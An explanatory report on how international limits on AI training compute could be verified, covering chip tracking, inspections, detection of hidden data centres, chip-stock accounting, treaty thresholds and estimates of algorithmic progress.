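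Nvidia has since built a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does some of this monitoring. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese news report, explains that Nvidia's data centre chips get a digital certificate in the factory. The tool collects measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate, and sends them to Nvidia. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the tool, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those chips are about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide count.

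Tracking chips is technically possible, at least when their owners cooperate, but it does not answer the objection about who is using them. Fleet Intelligence suits export controls better than a treaty. Nvidia receives the data, so China would have to trust an American company. Nvidia's certificates also do not cover Huawei's processors.

### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, US law did not yet require chipmakers to verify where their exported chips were, but Congress was close to passing such a requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected that forbidden users had them (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* say that congressional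 leaders have agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The act would leave the choice of method open. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists inspections, sworn statements from companies, and pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version from March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law. If the department accepted sworn statements alone, the act would add little, since smugglers have allegedly already used false export papers.

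In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Its new requirement for cloud companies makes the account more plausible, but cooperative customers are an easier test than smugglers or foreign governments, who would try to defeat the checks.

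The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require companies to have a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

### Checking what a chip has done

A chip in the right building could still be training a forbidden model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check past use without handing the model to inspectors. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to recover the file. The method has four steps:

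1. Software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights (another name for parameters) in the chip's memory, and stores a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer shows which run produced each hash. On computers that both sides trust, inspectors repeat short stretches of that run, starting from one saved copy of the model and checking that they arrive at the next.

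If the developer cannot match a hash to a declared run, the chip has done undeclared work. When a hash does match, inspectors can tell from the record how much compute the run used. They repeat only a few stretches of the run, which takes little computing, and the developer does not know in advance which ones they will choose.

Shavit's proposal is still only a design. The logging software would have to resist tampering by a state that has the chips in its own buildings, and recognise model weights disguised as other data. Repeating a run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips round their results and add numbers in slightly different orders. Inspectors would therefore need to allow for small differences, but not so much that a cheat could fake a result.

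### How many chips to check

Inspectors can monitor a large number of chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose 1% of a country's registered chips are doing forbidden work. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the probability that they find none of these is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the country has 100,000 registered chips or 10 million.

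The number of chips inspectors must check depends on the share that a secret project uses. A project with 10,000 chips would be using 1% of a country's stock of a million, but only 0.1% of a stock of 10 million. With the larger stock, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips for the same 95% chance of finding at least one of the project's chips. If their test recognised only half of the project's chips it examined, they would have to check about 6,000.

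Inspectors would also have to check often. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can finish a large training run in about a month, so inspectors who sampled chips once a year could find the evidence long after the developer had copied the model. If reading a log took minutes, an agency with a few hundred inspectors could easily check 3,000 chips a month. It would be harder to make a log that a hostile owner cannot falsify.

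### Evidence in published models

Model weights have already provided evidence of which chips developers used. Before training starts, a program fills the model with pseudorandom numbers, and their pattern depends partly on the design of the chip that generates them. Will Depue, a US researcher, reported in November 2026 that traces of this pattern can survive training. According to Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets*, he found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies are barred from importing, in six models from four Chinese developers. For one DeepSeek model, he reproduced 445 rows of starting values exactly with a Blackwell chip, but could not do so with an older H100. His results also matched the developers' own statements for all 24 models whose hardware they had already disclosed.

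The test provides stronger evidence than a tip from an unnamed official, because anyone with the right chip can repeat it. But a positive result does not prove smuggling, since Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips abroad. The test works only on published models, and a developer that knew about it could generate the starting values on a different chip.

### Six sources of evidence

Any single method can fail, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six. This working paper from the research organisation RAND draws on 18 expert interviews and a review of earlier research, and had not gone through formal peer review. The table gives the state of each method as the paper described it in July 2025.

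| Method | What it provides | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data on a chip | States may not trust the chip's maker | Some features on sale, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips | Analysts cannot yet prove that traffic matches declared work | Untested design |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of how much work the chips did, to compare with declarations | The comparison needs accurate models of each job's power use | Sensors exist, but the full method is an untested design |
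| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Usable with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and hacked files | Other states cannot easily check it | In use |

Security features in chips could reveal the most. Some advanced AI chips already support "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted against outsiders while the chip works on it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. Companies use confidential computing to protect their data from the owner of a computer they rent. Under a treaty, it would have to protect evidence from a government that controls the building housing the chips and perhaps the chipmaker.

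Network taps monitor chips from the outside. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, and a tap would copy that traffic for analysis on a small, secure cluster that both sides trust. States could fit some kinds of tap to existing hardware, but nobody has yet shown that analysts can use the traffic to rule out a hidden second computing job.

Power meters would support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much work a data centre's chips did, then check that the declared jobs add up to that amount. They also re-run parts of those jobs to verify the declarations. As with plutonium accounting, a small percentage error in a large total can hide something important. At 40% of peak, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 10%, a developer could hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP by spreading it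 over the year. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would need an estimate accurate to better than 1%.

Until such devices work, people would have to do most of the checking. Koopmanschap and Barten describe inspectors with continuous access to the chips, backed by tamper-proof cameras and whatever measurements are available. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to turn off those chips or, in the worst case, the whole site. Shutting machines down is the most dependable method, because inspectors can verify that a machine is off without new technology, but it is also the most disruptive.

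Baker and colleagues think that a fully developed version of each of the six methods could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The historical record is less encouraging for whistleblowers. The defector who described the Soviet biological weapons programme to Western governments came forward more than 15 years after it began, while a training run may last only a few weeks. Staff reports might expose a company or government that cheats year after year, but inspectors could not count on them to stop a single run.

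Their study also covers only jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. For such jobs, they found plausible solutions to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around the devices until engineers have built and tested better ones.

### What rivals could verify today

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine which agreements rival states could verify under conditions that make inspection difficult. They assume that distributed training works almost as well as training in one place, that methods improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

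Even so, according to the study, states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. They could also share chips or safety research today, if the sender accepted the risk of misuse. States cannot yet verify rules on what work data centres may do, but the study concludes that five years of serious effort would probably make this possible. Detailed rules for weapons that use AI would remain very hard to verify. The study also concludes that research and policy now could reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

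Their main proposal for data centres relies on a neutral data centre that the rival states would build and guard together. It would work as follows:

1. As a company's chips run, its equipment produces hashes of the models, data and code they use, and the other side receives the hashes.
2. The company later sends the models, data and code to the neutral centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there calculate the hashes again. If they match, the company has submitted what it really used.
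4. The other side's tests run on the files, and only the results leave the building.

This would meet much of Daley's demand that monitors collect only proof of compliance. The hashes could come from confidential computing in the chips or from new devices in the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues prefer not to add new features to the chips, because replacing enough hardware would take several years and the parties cannot fully inspect a finished chip without destroying it. Separate network devices could use older, simpler chips that both sides manufactured or tested together. In the study's most optimistic estimate, engineers could design and install the devices within months.

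No neutral data centre of this kind exists, and the network devices still need research. The forecasts of months and years are expert judgements about designs, not trial results. Harack and colleagues trust staff reports less than Baker and colleagues do, and would use them alongside technical checks but not base an agreement on them. Only the methods that rely on people are ready now, so this disagreement affects whether states could sign a treaty soon or would have to develop the equipment first.

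### A complete draft treaty

The most detailed plan for combining these methods comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation. It expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Its plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes the full text of a treaty to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and govern it through a council that other countries could join later.

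The draft's main numerical limits are these:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which means training an existing model further.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is hardware with the computing speed of one H100, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

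At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run without the required approval, but breaking the ban would take years. Linking several clusters would weaken this limit. A hundred of them, with 1,600 chips in all, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if the links did not slow them down.

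These limits are low by current standards. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, so inspectors would first have to determine whether chips were running a model or training one. The draft relies on inspectors with continuous access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant features that can make this check automatically.

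The draft also restricts research, because better methods could make a model more capable without using more compute. Inspectors would check that approved runs used only permitted methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The draft assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which would make monitoring them possible but intrusive.

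Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy their AI chips instead. A country that left the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild its hardware. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still benefit from existing AI, but this gives other countries much less warning if one breaks away. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

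They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now. This is credible for declared sites, because inspectors could have any suspicious machines turned off if the host government cooperated. It is harder to accept for the limit of 16 chips, which depends mainly on finding undeclared chips. Two servers with eight chips each would fit in an ordinary equipment room, and the methods of Baker and colleagues are for jobs that use thousands of chips.

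### Thresholds in laws and proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four proposals: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table compares these thresholds with those in the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. The numbers of H100s are approximate and are based on the chip's peak speed.

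| Law or proposal | Ban on training above | Duties, licence or monitoring above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California | None | 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| New York | None | 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
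| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s), ban above 10¹⁹ (10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s), ban above 10²⁰ (100,000) |

The strictest limit on training a new model is a thousand times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They also expect training runs of the same size to produce better models over time, so they would let the parties change the limits.

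The bans on total compute also matter less than they seem to when a proposal limits hardware too. Under Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the largest legal cluster would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of its peak speed, so the speed limit would constrain its owner long before the limit on total compute did. Aguirre's limit allows ten times the speed, so a cluster could reach the same total in about nine and a half months.

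A hardware limit is easier to check than a limit on total compute. Inspectors can count the chips in a cluster and look up their speed in an afternoon. To show that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need a reliable record of what the chips did for weeks. Shavit's logs, network taps and compute accounting are meant to provide that record. The European, Californian and New York laws avoid this problem because they impose duties on developers instead of capping training. They do not create a chip register or station inspectors in data centres. Developers calculate their own compute and decide whether they have crossed the threshold, which works only if regulators can penalise them for a false answer.

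## How small a hidden data centre can be found?

A chip register and on-site inspectors cover only declared or recorded chips. To find the rest, investigators have to distinguish data centres from ordinary buildings, which is harder for smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten analysed the problem for data centres of four sizes and concluded that this search is the part of a monitoring system most likely to fail first.

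They assume that a site needs about 1 kilowatt per H100, less than Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3. The table summarises their findings for a site whose owner is not trying to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Can satellites pick it out? | Other users of similar power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Yes | Large cryptocurrency mines |
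| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Yes, in most cases | Smelters, paper mills, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Probably not | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No | Millions of businesses |

Detection depends on a site's power use and heat, not on how many chips it has. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site with the computing speed of 10,000 H100s could draw less than 10 MW.

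### Cooling equipment in satellite images

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a 10 MW data centre has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. The equipment for this stands outside, where a satellite can photograph it. At this size, operators use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

The building can be small, because 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of tall cooling towers next to such a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

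A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that also stand on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but these pictures also show only the outside of the building, and a government can refuse to let aircraft fly over.

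The main test of this reasoning comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). This fits the argument about cooling, but four sites are very few. A program that could recognise half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so recognition could start to fail anywhere in that range.

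A search must also avoid false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellite images as a first filter and checking the results against other evidence.

Finding data centres is harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI's researchers look for large sites in news reports, permits and company documents, then check them against satellite images. The sites they have found hold about 15% of the world's AI chips. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI expects to miss some sites because no news story, rumour or database mentions them. It also warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power.

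That is ten times the size at which Clymer's program started to fail. The program only has to judge a picture that someone gives it, whereas Epoch AI's researchers first need a reason to look at a particular place. A government that could photograph and analyse a whole country would depend less on having such a reason.

### Electricity records

Many data centres run day and night, so their power use hardly changes over 24 hours. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night. A power company could search its records for large, steady users and give inspectors a list of places to visit.

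A list of data centres above 10 MW would be fairly short. Pilz and Heim, whose 2023 study Koopmanschap and Barten cite, estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 of them. The true number was probably higher, because their data missed some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were above 0.1 MW.

At one site per team per day, 100 teams would need about two weeks to check 1,325 sites and ten months to check 30,000. But the list would also include other steady users of power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, for example, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A 0.1 MW data centre uses no more power than many refrigerated warehouses or telephone exchanges. The United States alone has millions of commercial customers of about that size, and the same 100 teams would need 27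 years to visit a million of them.

Electricity records are also harder for a rival state to get than satellite images, because they belong to power companies in the suspected country, and that country would have to cooperate. Having both helps, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power.

### What people can reveal

Informants, staff and business records can lead investigators to a site that looks ordinary from outside. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), intelligence agencies would start with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work, much as they have when searching for secret weapons programmes. They could then use informants, intercepted messages and interviews with researchers or people close to them. Financial records might show that someone was renting chips or hiring specialists.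 In sting operations, undercover officers could offer researchers illegal work or ask chip owners to supply a secret project.

The same paper predicts that AI research will be harder to find than earlier weapons programmes were. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical presence, and the research can need relatively few chips.

Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared site. They also suggest checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, much as the IAEA compares the drawings of a nuclear plant with the building.

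Human sources are most useful when a project employs many people. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of reporting a secret site, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one reports it is 95% with 300 employees and just under 10% with ten. A government can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and punishing leaks. The Soviet biological weapons programme was not quickly given away by its staff, even though the staff was huge.

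Combining satellites, power records and human sources raises the chance of finding a hidden data centre, but by less for a small site. A smaller site gives off less heat, uses less power and employs fewer people, so all three methods are less likely to find it. If each method had an independent 50% chance of finding a site, at least one would find it 88% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, at least one would find it only 27% of the time.

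### Deliberate hiding

Most of these estimates assume that the owner has not tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government does try, nobody can fully rule out a secret data centre with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They did not study concealment in depth and say that the range of what is possible is very uncertain.

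The 10 MW figure could also be too pessimistic. It rests on a single analysis of public information, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not rule out finding smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may have informants, intercepted messages or better images. Western governments learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow even though it was inside a mountain.

But secret capabilities are hard to build into a treaty. A government deciding whether to sign could rely on what its intelligence agencies can detect, but it might not be able to prove a violation to others without exposing its sources, as the United States found with Russia's 9M729 missile.

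### How many chips could be hidden?

Investigators can also approach the problem from the other end, by counting the chips that companies have sold and subtracting those with a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with Epoch AI's figures:

| Owner | Millions of chips |
|---|---|
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 |
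| Total | 20.2 |

The figures are given in chips, but Epoch AI estimates total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. They therefore almost certainly measure computing power, and the number of physical chips would be different.

If the traced owners are hiding nothing, all secret data centres combined can hold at most the other 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace all but about a million of these. A million H100s running at 40% of peak speed could still perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours. But at one site they would need around 1,000 MW, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The physical signs of a data centre therefore limit the size of a single hidden site much more than the chip count does.

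Most of the untraced chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the "other" owners as including smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy chips for their own use. One of them, the cloud company CoreWeave, has 850 MW of data centre capacity, enough for about 650,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or almost a fifth of the "other" category. CoreWeave is well known and rents computing power to OpenAI. Its chips are "untraced" only because Epoch AI does not estimate its holdings separately.

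Some chips are in warehouses or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were in operation at the end of 2025. The other 4 million used no power and gave off no heat, so nobody could have found them with satellites or electricity records.

The figures for "traced" chips are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers estimated each company's share from Nvidia's reported revenue, analysts' figures and the companies' spending, rather than following individual chips from the factory to their owners. Such estimates can be wrong by a lot. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the group found it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "other" category. That error was as large as the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be unaccounted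 for. Estimates of smuggling are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the amount that reached China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If a company that size secretly lent its government 1% of its chips, the government would have the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, and the chips' recorded owner would still be correct. The limit of 4.5 million therefore applies to secret owners, but not to a government that cheats with the help of well-known companies.

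### Why the count should start at the factory

These weaknesses strengthen the case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for relying mainly on chip tracking. Inspectors at a chip factory don't have to search for hidden sites, and they can record each chip whether it is going to a site with 100 chips or 100,000. Once they register every new chip, the hidden stock cannot grow.

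Starting a register of new AI chips early matters because sales are rising quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate and no chips wore out, the register would cover 60% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84% after two, even if inspectors found none of the older chips. If governments waited a year, the unregistered stock would be 2.5 times as large. A treaty that capped production would slow the growth of the registered share, but it would also leave fewer chips to track.

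A government could get around the register by building a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today because advanced AI chips require such large and complex plants. Simpler factories might be enough if a violation came to need far less computing power, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect even those factories to be larger and easier to find than the data centres using their chips.

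## How fast are the hardware needs of capable AI falling?

A training run is easier to hide if it needs fewer chips. The hardware needed for any given level of AI capability keeps falling, for four reasons:

- Better training methods and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations.
- Faster and cheaper chips do the same calculations for less money and electricity.
- Through distillation, developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one.
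- Some developers publish their finished models, so users don't have to train anything.

Published statistics do not fully separate these. For example, a distilled model can look like evidence of better methods because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, not the larger model it learned from.

### Better methods and data

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that let a model reach the same capability with less compute. If these improvements cut the compute needed to a third each year, a developer can match a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later and 10²⁴ FLOP the year after that.

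The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a margin of error from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

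Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They then assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b.

Here C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the benefit of extra compute, and b the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share the same methods and data, so compute should explain most of the differences between them. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, log(F) must therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 each year, which means that the compute needed falls by a factor of

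e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty. Scher chose a capability score, listed each model that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Repeating this for other scores gave a median fall of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. After considering other research, Scher settled on an overall estimate of 20-fold a year.

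The table compares the three estimates. The range for the 2024 study comes from a later calculation that used newer data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes that calculation in a survey of such estimates.

| Estimate | Models | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012 to 2023 | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
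| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models, without those known to be distilled | Capability scale, with k from Llama models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher at MIRI (2025) | 2023 to 2025, including distilled models | Lines through the most efficient models | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around the overall estimate of 20 |

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Scher measured how quickly others catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. Followers know the goal is possible, may learn how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's output. Developers trying to build the most capable model have no better model to copy, so their methods may improve more slowly. The models in Scher's study also benefited from recent improvements in post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

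The rest of the difference is probably noise. Scher's individual lines ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. In the comments on the full version of the post, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 2025 study, called this spread a sign that the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two models with unusually inefficient training had inflated the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16, though the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah withdrew the second objection and agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall and Shah about 13-fold.

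A high rate supports MIRI's case for a treaty, but Scher published the data and the code, and one direct comparison also suggests a high rate. A small Qwen3 model that Alibaba released seven and a half months after a large Qwen2.5 model got better results with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year, although Scher picked the pair because both models were unusually efficient.

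The 2024 model was based on the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. One critic calculated that correcting for this could change the estimated rate several-fold. All three estimates also rely on test scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests.

Including margins of error, the rates in Epoch AI's survey range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author, who worked on some of the estimates, guesses 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50, but admits that this guess might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious 2-fold to 6-fold. It would be reasonable to plan for at least threefold and to treat 20-fold as a serious possibility for catching up. After three years, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 at the threefold rate, and two or three at Scher's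 median rate of 16-fold.

Much of this progress may also be wrongly called "algorithmic". If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains a large part of the gain. Developers now filter web text heavily, create synthetic examples for the tasks they care about, and spend billions of dollars on data.

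### Why small training runs gain less

Most estimates assume that a new method saves every developer the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 estimated in the 2024 study.

They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed about eightfold. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

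Their explanation is that some inventions save more compute as training runs get larger. The most important was the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold saving.

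The other such improvement was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Developers had been making models too large for their data, and the waste grew with scale. Correcting this saved another 3.7-fold. Savings multiply, so the two together come to about 1,300-fold. All the improvements in the reconstruction come to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, the two account for 88% of the total:

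log(1,309) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

A developer with little compute would have gained much less from the same inventions. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. But an H100 can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in less than a minute. A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be well above the scale at which they estimated the 3,360-fold gain, so their finding gives little reason to expect its developer to miss the larger gains.

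If most past savings in compute came from two inventions and the growth of training runs, progress could slow when runs stop growing. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Some transformers use only part of the model for each word, which saves about half the compute at any scale. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs as developers use more compute, but it does not improve relative to ordinary transformers after the initial saving.

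These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the runs used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The team did not test post-training or run its own experiments on data. The 88% figure is therefore better evidence that scale matters than of exactly how much it matters.

Researchers can often find new methods with very little hardware, even if the methods help mainly in large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have come from a laboratory with no more than eight H100s. The team that invented the transformer used a machine with less than a tenth of the computing speed of one H100. Barnett counted only the published experiments, so including failed attempts and later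 tests at larger scale would raise these figures. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year.

### Faster and cheaper chips

Better chips reduce the number of physical chips, the cost and the electricity needed for a training run. They do not change how many FLOP the run takes, or how many H100-equivalents can finish it in a month.

Epoch AI calculates speed per dollar by dividing the total peak speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. This figure has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (uncertainty range 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. At 2025 prices, the newer GB300 provided 2.3 times as much speed per dollar as the H100.

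These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and a real training run may gain more or less. Buyers also pay different prices, since smugglers charge extra and Google gets its own chips at close to the cost of making them.

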